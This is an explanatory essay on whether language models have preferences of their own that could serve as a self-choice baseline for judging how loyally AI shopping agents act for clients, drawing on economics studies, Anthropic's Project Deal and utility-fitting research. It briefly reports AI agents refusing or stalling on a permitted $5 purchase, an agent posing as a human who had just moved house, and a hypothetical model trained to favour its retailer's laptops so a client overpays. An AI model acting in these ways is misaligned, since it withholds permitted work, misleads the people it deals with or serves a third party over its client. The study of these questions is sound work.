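# Whether a language model has preferences of its own that can serve as a self-choice baseline

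## Comparing what agents do for themselves with what they do for clients

In economics, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person or firm, called the principal. A homeowner who hires an estate agent is a principal, and so is a saver who follows a financial adviser's recommendations. Principals hire agents largely because agents know more than they do, but this also makes the agents' work hard for principals to check. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, can now act as agents by shopping, selling and haggling for people. An AI agent that does this for a principal is a delegate.

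Suppose a house would sell for $400,000 today, and three more weeks of viewings would probably raise the price to $412,000. The estate agent keeps 1.5% of the price. Waiting is worth nearly $12,000 to the owner but only $180 to the agent, who would have to spend those weeks on phone calls and showings, so he has a reason to recommend the current offer. If the owner would have wanted to wait and he talks her out of it, the money she forgoes is an agency cost, which is what a principal loses because the agent does not act as the principal would want.

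Agency costs are hard to measure because nobody observes the sale that a perfectly faithful agent would have made. One workaround is to look at how a real estate agent sells his own house, since he brings the same skill to the job but keeps the full price and bears the full delay. His conduct when acting for himself is the self-choice baseline, and any shortfall in what he does for clients may be an agency cost. The same test could be run on a language model by having it buy one laptop for itself and one for a client, then comparing the choices. This presupposes that the model has preferences, in the thin sense of stable dispositions to choose one thing over another, which don't require feelings.

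The best-known use of this method on people is Levitt and Syverson's (2008) study of estate agents, *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*. It used nearly 100,000 home sales in the Chicago suburbs, about 3,300 of them sales of agents' own homes. Because agents may own nicer houses than their clients, the study controls for the house characteristics in the sales records. Agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more (about $15,000 on a $400,000 house) and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Both differences are in the direction we would expect from agents' commissions, because an agent paid a small percentage of the price gains from a quick sale and loses little from a low price. The distortion was larger where agents had a greater informational advantage over their clients.

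### Gaps that are not disloyalty

Later work casts serious doubt on that result. In *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018) found a similar premium of 3 to 4% in Phoenix and Atlanta when they used ordinary controls, but it dissipated when they added information from the text of the listings. A listing can mention a new kitchen, for example, that the database doesn't record. If agents' own houses have more new kitchens, the higher prices those kitchens bring look like the result of extra effort by the agent. The published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* by Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), concludes that earlier studies had mistaken the effect of this missing information for a market distortion.

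Results from Phoenix and Atlanta do not directly overturn the original estimate for Chicago. Also, agents write the listings, and if they write better ones for their own houses, controlling for the text removes part of the service under study. Still, the starting premium was about the same size in all three places, so it would be rash to treat the 3.7% as settled. It may reflect differences between the houses rather than differences in how agents sell them.

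In medicine, gaps between what agents do for themselves and what they do for clients have other causes. Obstetricians in the United States usually earn more from a caesarean section than from a vaginal delivery. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) examines whether doctors have fewer caesareans when they are the patients. Johnson and Rehavi matched California birth records from 1996 to 2005 with the state's register of doctors and found 3,286 physicians among the first-time mothers in their main sample. In hospitals not owned by a health insurer, these women were 2.14 percentage points (7%) less likely to have a caesarean than mothers in other educated families, after controls for demographics and medical risk. The difference came entirely from caesareans performed after an attempt at labour. In Texas, physicians were 8.5% less likely to have a caesarean, and 6.5% less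 likely when compared with other patients of the same obstetrician.

The comparison with insurer-owned hospitals, where a caesarean costs the hospital money, makes the result more telling. Other mothers had caesarean rates almost 5 percentage points lower there than elsewhere, while physician-mothers had about the same rate in both. Physician-mothers and their babies also had fewer complications of several kinds, at least outside the insurer's hospitals, so their lower caesarean rate does not seem to have come with extra risk.

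Johnson and Rehavi compare how obstetricians treat informed and less informed clients. Other obstetricians delivered the physician-mothers' babies, so the study does not provide a self-choice baseline. Knowledge does appear to drive the difference in treatment. In Texas, mothers whose specialty bore on childbirth had rates about 4 points below those of non-physicians, while physicians in less relevant fields were only slightly below. This is decent evidence that the agents' pay shifts treatment when the client cannot judge it.

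Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011), in *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, come closer to a self-choice baseline. They gave primary care physicians a scenario with two treatments, one with better odds of surviving a fatal illness and the other without some unpleasant side effects. They randomly assigned physicians to say either which they would choose as the patient or which they would recommend to a patient. In the colon cancer scenario, 37.8% of those choosing for themselves picked the deadlier treatment, compared with 24.5% of those making a recommendation.

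Nobody stood to earn a commission on either answer. A doctor who would personally accept a higher risk of death to avoid living with the side effects may think it wrong to accept that risk for somebody else. *Physicians’ views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* (2024) offers a similar explanation for earlier findings in end-of-life care, including an Israeli survey in which over two thirds of physicians would not want a feeding tube for themselves if they had advanced dementia and trouble eating. Doctors deciding for patients answer to social norms, their workplace and the family, and they may feel free of these pressures when deciding for themselves. So a difference between what people choose for themselves and what they choose for others can come from moral scruples as well as greed, a possibility that laboratory studies of people choosing for others address directly.

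### Bad service and no gap

The method can also fail in the opposite direction. Commissions on mutual funds give financial advisers a reason to recommend expensive ones, and a self-choice comparison seems well suited to detecting this. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2021) uses account records from two Canadian firms for 1999 to 2013. The records cover 488,263 clients and, unusually, the personal portfolios of 3,276 of the advisers.

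The advisers invested their own money in much the same way as their clients' money:

| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual fund expenses | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Share of assets in passive funds, such as index funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average rank of purchased funds by the previous year's return (100 = best) | 60 | 63 |
| Annual turnover in ordinary accounts | 34% | 52% |

Where advisers and clients differ, the advisers mostly look a little worse. After all fees, commissions and adjustment for risk, both groups earned about 3% a year less than passive benchmarks. The average client account held about 55,300 Canadian dollars, so that shortfall comes to about 1,660 dollars a year. The gap between advisers and clients ranged from −5 to +21 hundredths of a percentage point, depending on the model used to adjust for risk.

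Linnainmaa and colleagues found several pieces of evidence against the idea that advisers held bad funds to persuade clients to buy them too. More than 400 advisers stopped advising during the period, and most kept their accounts at the old firm. They went on buying actively managed funds with the same fee ranking as before, though they had no clients left to persuade. The resemblance between an adviser's portfolio and his clients' was, if anything, stronger among advisers with more of their own money at stake. The average adviser would also have earned 0.75% a year more by copying his clients' portfolios exactly. This is hard to explain if he held bad funds only to persuade clients, since he would then have had no reason to buy additional ones just for himself.

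These advisers mostly believed in what they were selling. Requiring them to put the client first would not help much, because they already treated clients as they treated themselves. Linnainmaa and colleagues do not rule out conflicts of interest for some advisers, or at other firms and in other countries. An earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. Such cases are consistent with an average gap near zero.

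The self-choice method detects disloyalty but not error, because its standard is the agent's own judgement. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite the example of pharmacists, who tend to buy the cheaper store brand over the national brand, so "do for me what you would do for yourself" is good advice to give a pharmacist. The same advice would have changed almost nothing if given to these financial advisers. Detecting error requires a standard from outside the agent, such as the return on an index fund or, in an experiment, a value assigned to the item.

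### What the gap contains

These cases fit into one piece of bookkeeping. Take an outcome with a number attached, such as a sale price. Let S be the price the agent gets when selling for himself and C the price he gets for the client. Now imagine two perfectly loyal agents. One has the client's tastes, but knows and believes everything the real agent knew and believed when selling for himself; call his price T. The other also has the client's tastes, but has only the information and beliefs that the real agent brought to the client's sale; call his price L. Then, as a matter of arithmetic,

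S − C = (L − C) + (S − T) + (T − L)

The difference L − C is disloyalty, because it separates what a loyal agent would have done for this client, knowing the same things, from what the real agent did. S − T comes from tastes alone, and T − L from information or beliefs alone. No researcher sees S and C for the identical house at the identical moment, so the measured gap carries one more term:

measured gap = disloyalty + difference in tastes + difference in information or beliefs + measurement noise

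"Noise" has to cover systematic mismatches, like the new kitchens, as well as luck.

Suppose an agent sells his own house for $412,000 and a client's similar house for $400,000. The client has to move by September and the agent had no deadline, so a loyal agent selling under her deadline would have settled for $407,000. The agent also knew that his own roof was sound but didn't know whether hers was, which would lower a loyal agent's price to $404,000. Disloyalty therefore accounts for only $4,000 of the $12,000 gap, and treating the whole gap as agency cost would overstate that cost threefold.

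The equation also explains why the Canadian advisers show no gap between what they do for themselves and what they do for clients. A mistaken belief that the agent applies to everyone shifts S, T, L and C together, so it drops out of every difference. This seems likely to matter a lot for delegates, because the same model, with the same misconceptions about laptops, would be buying in both conditions. A gap of zero also need not mean that every term is zero, since an agent who is lazy with clients' affairs but careless with his own money could produce one too.

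When the agents are people, researchers can often control the unwanted terms. It helps a lot that people want money for themselves. An estate agent and his client both prefer a higher price, so researchers know what the agent wants when he sells his own house. The remaining differences in taste are minor ones, such as patience or a deadline. Information is easier to hold roughly constant when the same agent works the same local market for himself and for others, and Johnson and Rehavi could vary it by comparing specialties. Richer records reduce the noise. Researchers can also follow the same person into and out of the job, or randomly assign which question each person answers, as Ubel and colleagues did.

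### What the comparison asks of a language model

None of this automatically carries over to a language model, which has no rent to pay and no obvious use for a laptop. When a prompt tells it to buy one for itself, it will probably produce a choice and a price, but S may then be a number that exists only because someone asked for it. The measured gap can reveal something about loyalty only if five conditions hold.

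1. The model's choices fit one ranking and, where money is involved, imply prices. If a model picks laptop A over B, B over C, and C over A, there is no self-choice for its work to fall short of. Bargaining needs more than a ranking. To judge whether $950 was too much to pay on a client's behalf, an evaluator has to know roughly where the model would have stopped on its own account.

2. The choices survive irrelevant changes of wording. "Buy this for yourself" and "buy this for Maria" are different strings of words, and some of the difference in behaviour may come from the words alone. If reversing the order of the options moves the choice as much as changing the beneficiary does (the party who is said to receive the outcome), the gap is uninterpretable. Running the same two prompts ten thousand times would not help, since that averages out luck but leaves a wording effect intact.

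3. The preferences belong to the model and not to a role given in the prompt. A persona is the character a model presents in a conversation, which training, the prompt or both can set. A model under instructions to be a thrifty pensioner should shop like one. The phrase "for yourself" might also summon a character, perhaps a generic human shopper, and then the baseline describes that shopper's tastes and may change with the next set of instructions.

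4. The preferences guide what the model does as well as what it says. A stated preference is what a model says it would choose when nothing follows from the answer. A performed choice is one the model then has to carry out, such as doing the task it picked. Estate agents sold real houses and kept the money, whereas the physicians in the colon cancer scenario only filled in a survey. A delegate's work for a client consists of actions, so a baseline built from its answers to hypothetical questions compares two different things unless the answers predict the actions.

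5. The "for yourself" condition differs from the "for the client" condition only in the beneficiary. Studies of people do not always manage this. The Canadian advisers collected commissions on their own purchases, which raised their returns by 0.66% a year after other charges, so the same fund was a better deal for them than for a client. With a model the trouble is likely to be worse. A prompt about a client tends to bring a budget, a deadline and a duty of care along with it, and any of these could change the purchase even if the model were indifferent to who ends up with the laptop.

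## What would make a preference the model's own

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) records a case of a language model buying something for itself. It describes a small market that the company ran among its San Francisco staff for a week in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees took part, each with a budget of $100. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed them for a few minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. A Claude agent then traded for each of them on the company's chat platform, without checking back. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, but the employees later exchanged goods according to only one, in which the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

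One employee, Mikaela, told her agent to buy itself a gift. The agent offered $3 for a listing of 19 ping-pong balls. It explained that its human had said it could buy one thing under $5 for itself, and that the balls were just the kind of weird thing it would want. The seller brought the balls to the office, where Anthropic keeps them on Claude's behalf.

Claude shopped for 69 people and once for itself. It isn't clear that the purchase it made for itself shows anything about what Claude wants, though an evaluator might hope to use it as a self-choice baseline for the purchases it made for other people.

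### Four explanations for one purchase

The agent may have a taste for ping-pong balls, or for odd objects in general, but it may also have been following instructions. The agent said that it "could" buy something, while Anthropic writes that Mikaela instructed it to. If she only gave permission, the agent could have declined, so buying anything at all is some evidence that it wanted something. If she gave an order, only its choice of item is evidence, and it had few items to choose from. The median price across the four runs was $12, so a $5 limit ruled out most of what sold. The $3 offer also doesn't show how much the agent valued the balls, because Mikaela was paying and the agent had nothing else to spend the money on.

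The agent may instead have worked out what a whimsical AI would buy, and bought that. Claude can be good at such guesses. In the same market, an agent with only a short interview to go on bought its principal the exact snowboard he already owned. Claude can presumably also guess what people would enjoy seeing an AI buy itself.

Or the agent may just have echoed the listing. The seller's agent had advertised the balls as "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility", and the buyer gave those words as its reason for wanting them. If a human shopper did this, we might think the advertisement had persuaded her. Every agent in the real run used Claude Opus 4.5, so one copy of Claude wrote the pitch and another repeated it. Language models tend to copy the style of the text they are continuing, and this text was already in Claude's style.

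Some simple experiments would help separate these explanations. To test for an echo, an experimenter could give the florid description to a stapler and list the balls as "19 ping-pong balls, used". If the agent now buys the stapler, the description explains the choice. To test for obedience, the experimenter could tell the agent that it is free to buy nothing and leave the money with Mikaela. To test for a guess, another copy of Claude could shop for a whimsical robot in a short story. If it chooses the same presents for the robot that Claude chose for itself, the purchase gives us no reason to credit Claude with a taste of its own. A taste should also survive a higher price, so the experimenter could charge $4.50 for the balls while a dull alternative stays at $1.

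The four runs were a small first test of this. Mikaela's agent presumably had the same instructions in each run, while the agents wrote new listings each time, so buying ping-pong balls in all four would have been evidence that her agent wasn't merely echoing a listing's wording. Anthropic does not report in the main write-up what her agent bought in the other three runs.

Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues report a very different result in the nearest comparison, *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*. They gave eleven AI agents the details of a $5 payment card and told them to spend the money however they liked. Seven refused, one stalled and three gave the money to charity. Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly newer model than the one that bought the balls, replied that it had no personal desires and no use for purchases. This evidence is weak. The paper uses real data but was written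 as a joke for a humorous computer science conference, and each setup was tried only once. Several agents refused because of rules about handling card numbers, and Opus had seen a draft of the paper in its working folder. Still, the contrast should worry anyone who wants to use either answer as a baseline, because closely related models expressed delight at a gift in one setting and denied having any desires in the other.

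One ChatGPT agent, which had access to its account holder's past conversations, gave the $5 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and explained that the cause suited the account holder's work in cybersecurity. With the memory switched off, the same agent gave to Doctors Without Borders. Cesarano and colleagues conclude that in the first case it "was not choosing for itself". The prompt had told the agent that the money was its own, but it apparently chose based on the account holder's preferences.

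Project Deal also produced a case where it is unclear who was choosing. Two agents were arranging a day out with an employee's dog when one apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into its new place and now had a "conversation-starting chair". Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a human chatting online and had lost track of its position as an AI agent. Another employee had asked his agent to bargain as a sad cowboy, but nobody had asked this agent to play a role. If Mikaela had made her offer to this agent, it might well have bought a lamp, and that choice would have reflected the tastes of the imaginary person it was playing.

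### Four accounts of a model's own preference

More experiments would settle how the purchase came about, but not whether a choice with that history counts as Claude's own preference, because philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what "own" requires.

The least demanding view is that a stable disposition to choose is enough for a preference, and that the preference belongs to whatever has the disposition. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) explicitly adopt this view in *AI Revealed Preferences* so that they can leave aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. Repeated choices are evidence of a disposition if they show a pattern. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then do the task they chose, and found, for example, that models tended to avoid long versions of tedious jobs. Mikaela's agent has made only one purchase, which is almost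 no evidence by this standard, but a hundred purchases from shuffled lists of cheap items could show a pattern.

The dispositional view counts too many dispositions as preferences. Several of the models that Wang and colleagues tested strongly tended to favour an option because of its position in the prompt. That is a stable disposition to choose, but it would be silly to say that a model likes whatever comes first. Wang and colleagues sensibly remove the effect of position before they score how much a model likes a task, but this relies on a view about which dispositions are preferences, which the dispositional definition alone doesn't provide.

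One fix is to count only dispositions that respond to the options themselves and not to how someone presents them. This distinction is usually clear for people, since a shopper can pick up a ping-pong ball and bounce it, but it is harder to draw for Claude, which had only a description of the balls. If an agent reliably buys whatever has the most florid listing, it's hard to say whether it prefers florid prose or is just swayed by it.

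Interpretationists, who draw mostly on the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that an agent wants something if the best overall explanation of its behaviour treats it as pursuing that thing in light of its beliefs. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher who co-supervised the study by Wang and colleagues, is among those who have applied this view to AI systems. The view requires more than a pattern, because a want has to explain many kinds of behaviour, including behaviour in situations that nobody planned as a test. If Mikaela's agent wanted ping-pong balls, we would expect it to raise its offer when another buyer turned up, look elsewhere if the seller withdrew, and turn down 19 golf balls at the same price. If it did all of this, its behaviour would be hard to dismiss as an echo.

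Several interpretations may fit the same behaviour. An agent that wants ping-pong balls would act this way, but so might an agent that wants to give Mikaela a good story, or one that takes her instruction very seriously. With people, we can rule out most strange interpretations because we know roughly what humans need, but we have no such knowledge about Claude. Because Claude learned from a vast amount of human writing, it will often talk as if it has ordinary human wants, whether or not it has any.

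The agent with the new chair shows how misleading messages can be, since its messages fit a person who has just moved house. Interpretationists can answer that this reading fails as soon as somebody tries to visit. That seems right, but it means they need to see a lot of behaviour before they can choose between interpretations, and a bargaining experiment usually collects only a few messages and a price.

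Looking inside the model might break the tie. People choose ice cream partly because they register it as good. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) look for a counterpart in models, which they call an evaluative representation. This is an internal state that encodes how favourable an option is to the model in its current context, rather than a plain fact about the option, such as that ice cream is cold.

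Gilg and colleagues propose three tests for such a state: it should predict what the model chooses, change when the model's evaluation of the same option changes, and affect the choice when researchers alter it artificially. They report a pattern of activity that passes all three in one open model, though altering the state had no comparable effect in a second, larger model. In the ping-pong case, the evidence would be a state that ranked the balls above the other cheap items before the agent wrote its offer, and still did so after someone rewrote the listing.

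Even if researchers found such a state, we could still ask whose preference it was. A program that continues human writing has to keep track of what each speaker likes to get the next line right. Similarly, a novelist writing about a miser uses her idea of what the miser finds attractive to decide everything the miser does, but she may be generous herself. So even the causal test, the most demanding of the three, does not rule out that the state encodes a character's likings. Gilg and colleagues find that their pattern favours harmful tasks once a prompt has set up an evil character.

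Other writers think the novelist comparison is close to literally true, except that no novelist is behind the characters. The pseudonymous janus argued in the 2022 essay *Simulators* that a language model simulates characters, and that goals belong to the characters rather than the model. In *Nature* in 2023, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made the related argument that chatbots play roles. In the persona selection model, which Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah proposed in 2026, a model first learns to produce many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. These writers do not all agree about what, if anything, lies behind the characters. On the most deflationary view, a character bought the ping-pong balls and nothing behind the character chose them.

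If that is right, preferences should change with the character, and no constant set of likings should remain underneath. Gilg and colleagues looked for such a set and found no clear sign of one, although most of their characters came from prompts, and a character trained in more deeply might behave differently. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot that plays twenty questions and claims to have an object in mind. If its last reply is rerun several times, it may reveal a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. Claude's wish for a gift could be like this. If the market were rerun, Claude might ask for a candle instead and say it had always wanted one.

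But a character in a chat window can do things that a novelist's miser can't, such as spend a real person's money, as Mikaela's agent did. If the same character appears whenever the model is working, and what it likes determines which real purchases are made, it is hard to see what a further chooser behind it would add. Gilg and colleagues lean slightly this way on the different question of what can have welfare. They suggest that having welfare probably requires broadly consistent preferences, and that personas are therefore better candidates than models.

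### The argument from training

Some people will find all of this beside the point. Whatever Claude likes, its developer made it like, so surely the liking is the developer's. The argument goes like this:

1. A model's dispositions to choose result from its training.
2. Developers design that training to serve their own purposes.
3. If one party instils a disposition in another to serve its own purposes, the disposition does not belong to the second party.
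4. So a model's dispositions to choose are not its own.

The first premise is hard to dispute if "training" includes the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Prompts also affect what a model chooses, but only because training made the model responsive to them.

The second premise is weaker, because developers do not intend everything their training produces. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody purposely trained many of the preferences they found. A company that sells automated office work has no reason to want a model that avoids tedious tasks, and no obvious training goal explains why models avoid real estate work. Their argument is plausible, but they had no copies of the models from before the later stages of training, so they could not trace any of these preferences to its source.

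The argument as it stands doesn't cover accidental preferences. Someone could try to extend it to them by strengthening the third premise to say that no disposition with an outside cause belongs to the one who has it. But then people would have no preferences of their own either, since nobody picks her genes or her first language.

Even the original third premise gives the wrong result for people. Suppose a woman who owns a music shop makes her daughter practise the piano every day, hoping that the girl will take over the business. At thirty the daughter is a dentist, but she plays most evenings, pays for her own lessons and has turned down a flat because the piano would not fit up the stairs. Her mother instilled this love of the piano for selfish reasons, but it is plainly the daughter's own because of the role it plays in her life now.

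The parallel with upbringing fails in several ways, however. The daughter had wants before her mother began shaping them. She got bored, liked some tunes better than others and could have come to hate the piano, as many children do. A model starts as a large set of random numbers, with no likes or dislikes that could resist training. The mother also lost most of her power when her daughter left home, whereas a developer can retrain a model after release and a business that deploys it can rewrite its instructions at any time. And if the daughter says she is glad to love the piano, we can give her answer some weight. A model's approval of its own preferences is much weaker evidence, because developers train models on how to talk about themselves.

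These differences may matter a lot for whether anyone owes a model moral consideration. For measuring loyalty, the most important one is that the developer can keep changing the model, since a baseline taken before an update may be useless after it. An evaluator can avoid this problem by testing the same version of the model, under fixed instructions, when it chooses for itself and when it chooses for the client.

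Even if a preference is the model's own, its source can still spoil the comparison. Suppose a retailer trains a shopping model, and the training leaves it with a preference for the retailer's own laptops. The model pays $950 for one when it shops for itself and $950 for the same one when it shops for Maria, though a better laptop was on sale for $900. The self-choice gap is zero, and the preference may be as much the model's own as the daughter's love of the piano, but Maria has still overpaid for a worse computer. The comparison hides this problem just as it hid the Canadian financial advisers' mistakes, but here the retailer profits from the preference and may have trained it into the model on purpose.

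### A stable chooser

A self-choice baseline requires a disposition to choose that concerns the goods rather than the phrasing of the listing. The disposition must also extend beyond the choices already tested, because an evaluator wants to use what a model did in one set of purchases to judge its conduct in another. The interpretationist's demand for a want that explains many kinds of behaviour is useful here. The baseline doesn't require consciousness, since Levitt and Syverson's comparison would work just as well if estate agents took no pleasure in money. Evidence from inside the model would help when behaviour is ambiguous, but to the extent that the method worked for people, it worked without internal evidence.

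The baseline requires the same chooser in both halves of the comparison, but that chooser can be a character. Suppose the Assistant persona, the helpful character a chat model presents by default, buys one laptop for itself and one for Maria. We can then compare two choices by one character, whether or not there is another chooser behind the character.

But comparing prices can be misleading if the words "for yourself" make the model play a different character. Suppose Claude acts as a careful assistant when buying a laptop for Maria and refuses to pay more than $900. Told to buy the same laptop for itself, it becomes the whimsical AI of the ping-pong balls, doesn't take the money seriously and pays $960. These prices come from two different characters, so they don't show how either one's bargaining for a client compares with its bargaining for itself. An evaluator who saw only the prices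 might wrongly conclude that Claude bargains harder for its clients than for itself, and might even commend it for this.

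## Fitting utilities and prices to a model's choices

One purchase of ping-pong balls can't show whether a model's choices follow a ranking, so researchers collect thousands of choices. They then try to assign each option a number, its fitted utility, so that the model tends to pick the option with the higher number. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version of this method that later researchers have reused.

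Mazeika and colleagues began with 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some concern the world at large, such as a fall in global poverty. Others concern the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or $500,000, or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. The researchers showed the model two outcomes labelled A and B and asked it to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. Many models are biased towards one letter, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. If a model picks a kayak over a horse 9 times out of 10 when the kayak is option A, and 5 times out of 10 when it is option B, the kayak's pooled score is 14 out of 20, or 70%.

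A list of 500 outcomes makes 124,750 pairs, most of which aren't worth asking about. For example, asking repeatedly whether a model prefers $500,000 to an asteroid strike reveals little. The researchers therefore started with a random sample of pairs and fitted provisional utilities to the model's answers. They then asked mainly about pairs whose utilities were close together and whose outcomes had rarely come up.

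The numbers come from a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome x as a bell curve with mean μx and variance σx², because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Each time a pair comes up, it is as if the chooser draws one value from each curve and picks the option with the higher value. The probability of choosing x over y is then

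P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose the kayak's mean is 1 higher than the horse's and both variances are 1. The expression in brackets is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the model should choose the kayak about 76% of the time. If both variances were 4, the same difference in means would give only 64%. A computer searches for the means and variances that come closest to the observed percentages.

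The fitting procedure can adjust 500 means and 500 variances, so a fairly close fit to the answers it uses would not be impressive. The researchers therefore test the fitted numbers on held-out pairs, checking how often the model chose the option with the higher fitted mean. If the model had answered at random, this would happen about half the time.

### Completeness and transitivity

A single set of numbers can represent a chooser's preferences only if those preferences are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences with both properties coherent.

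They tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced. To measure transitivity, they drew random sets of three outcomes and checked for cycles, where a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of these sets, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Accuracy on held-out pairs also rose steadily with model scale. The models also answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, and the largest ones named their own top-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

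The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisive each model was and found that larger models were more so. But an indifferent chooser also has complete preferences, and the prompt forces a choice even from a model with no view. A later replication counted any reply that wasn't a clear choice as half a vote for each option. Under this rule, an agent that refused to spend its $5, as most of Cesarano and colleagues' agents did, would appear to like all the possible purchases equally. The rule therefore treats someone who wants neither of two laptops the same as someone who would be happy with either, although only the second person should buy one.

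The replication, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), fitted rankings to seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. It also tested whether the preferred outcomes worked as incentives and found that they did not. The outcomes came from four domains: saving people of various religions, saving people from various countries, saving animals, and enacting political policies. For each model, the paper ranked 136 to 168 outcomes separately in each domain and held out 5% of the pairs for testing.

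The fitted utilities predicted the held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944. Accuracy ranged from 0.889 to 1.000 across the 28 combinations of model and domain. Even Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, averaged 0.936. That may mean a model no longer has to be very large to choose coherently, though a list of similar outcomes could also be easier to rank consistently than the mixed list that Mazeika and colleagues used. Either way, language models are unlikely to be answering such questions at random.

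### Coherent answers from a simple rule

Coherence is necessary for a self-choice baseline but not sufficient. Suppose a model always follows the rule "prefer the option that sounds kinder". If x sounds kinder than y, and y sounds kinder than z, then x sounds kinder than z, so the model's choices contain no cycles. The fitted utilities would predict held-out pairs almost perfectly. The same is true of any rule that scores each option separately and picks the higher score. If a model always chose the longer description, for example, its fitted utilities would reflect only word count.

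Some of the coherence in the replication may come from models choosing whichever outcome has the larger number. Outcomes in three of the four domains include a number, such as 60 giant pandas saved. Within each species, religion or country, fitted utility rose almost perfectly with the number saved. In the religion domain, every model's three highest-ranked outcomes involved saving 1,000 people, and its three lowest-ranked involved saving one. Choosing to save more lives is sensible, but a model can do it just by comparing two numbers.

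The policies have no such numbers, but mean accuracy on them was still 0.921. However, the kindness rule might do rather well on them. The models' favourites included a larger child tax credit and an end to mandatory minimum sentences for non-violent offences, while their least favourites included mass deportation, a wider death penalty and compulsory military service. The fit would be equally good whether a model ranks policies this way because it cares about people, because it has learned which answers its developers approve of, or because the words "death penalty" sound harsh.

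A good fit also doesn't show whose ranking it is, because one model can produce very different rankings depending on the part it plays. Mazeika and colleagues also had a model answer as various American politicians. The utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13.

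A ranking can also reflect real preferences and still be useless as a baseline for shopping choices. A model may have firm preferences about policies but none between two laptops of the same make, one with a larger screen and one with a longer battery life. An evaluator who plans to use laptops in the comparison has to fit the ranking to the model's choices between laptops.

### From a ranking to a price

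Buying and bargaining require prices as well as rankings. The usual measure is willingness to pay, the highest price at which a chooser would still buy an item or a feature. Fitted utilities do not provide this directly, because they have no unit. Doubling every mean and standard deviation in a Thurstonian model leaves all its predictions unchanged, so a laptop with a fitted utility of 1.4 could be worth $90 or $9,000.

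One solution is to include sums of money among the options and see where the laptop ranks among them. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar with lives and well-being. They fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of N units of each good, then calculated how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

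To apply the method to cash, suppose the utility of receiving N dollars is 0.5 ln N − 2, and the laptop's utility is 1.4. The two are equal when ln N is 6.8, so the laptop is worth about $900. But because utility depends on the logarithm of the dollar amount, a small error in utility becomes a large error in dollars. If the laptop's fitted utility is off by up to 0.2 in either direction, its value could be anything from about $600 to $1,340, and an evaluator could not tell whether $950 was too much. An error of this size is quite possible, since Mazeika and colleagues accepted curves with typical errors of up to about 0.22.

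Another approach is to vary the price until the model's choice changes. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) told six models that they were assistants making decisions for a user, then offered the user money in return for some discomfort. They defined the price of the discomfort as the payment the model accepted half the time. For an hour in a waiting room, the price was €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a five-kilometre walk, it ranged from €1.64 for Llama 3.3 70B to €22.25 for GPT-4o.

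Some answers didn't fit any price. In at least one scenario, every model tended to reject or undervalue payments that involved no discomfort, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When asked why, models often said the offer was suspicious. That suspicion is reasonable, but it means the answers partly reflect how much the model trusted the offer. DeepSeek V3 also had a less reasonable tendency to refuse round sums, such as €10 and €100, for waiting.

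### Would the model pay for a harbour view?

Most goods have several features, and an evaluator may want a price for each. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) adapted a method that economists use on hotel guests. They described rooms that differed in view, floor, mini bar, guest smartphone, club access, cancellation terms and price, which ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. They paired the 480 possible rooms at random, and the model had to choose one room from each of the 240 pairs for a user.

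They analysed the choices with a multinomial logit model. Like the Thurstonian model, it assumes that the chooser usually picks the option with the higher utility but sometimes doesn't. The difference is that it builds a room's utility from its features:

V = constant + βview × view + βfloor × floor + … + βprice × price

With two rooms, the probability of choosing room A is 1/(1 + e^(VB − VA)), where VA and VB are the rooms' utilities. Each feature's coefficient, β, measures how much it adds to utility, and the coefficient on price should be negative. If a harbour view adds as much utility as an extra HK$264 takes away, the model would pay up to HK$264 for the view. Willingness to pay for the view is therefore −βview/βprice.

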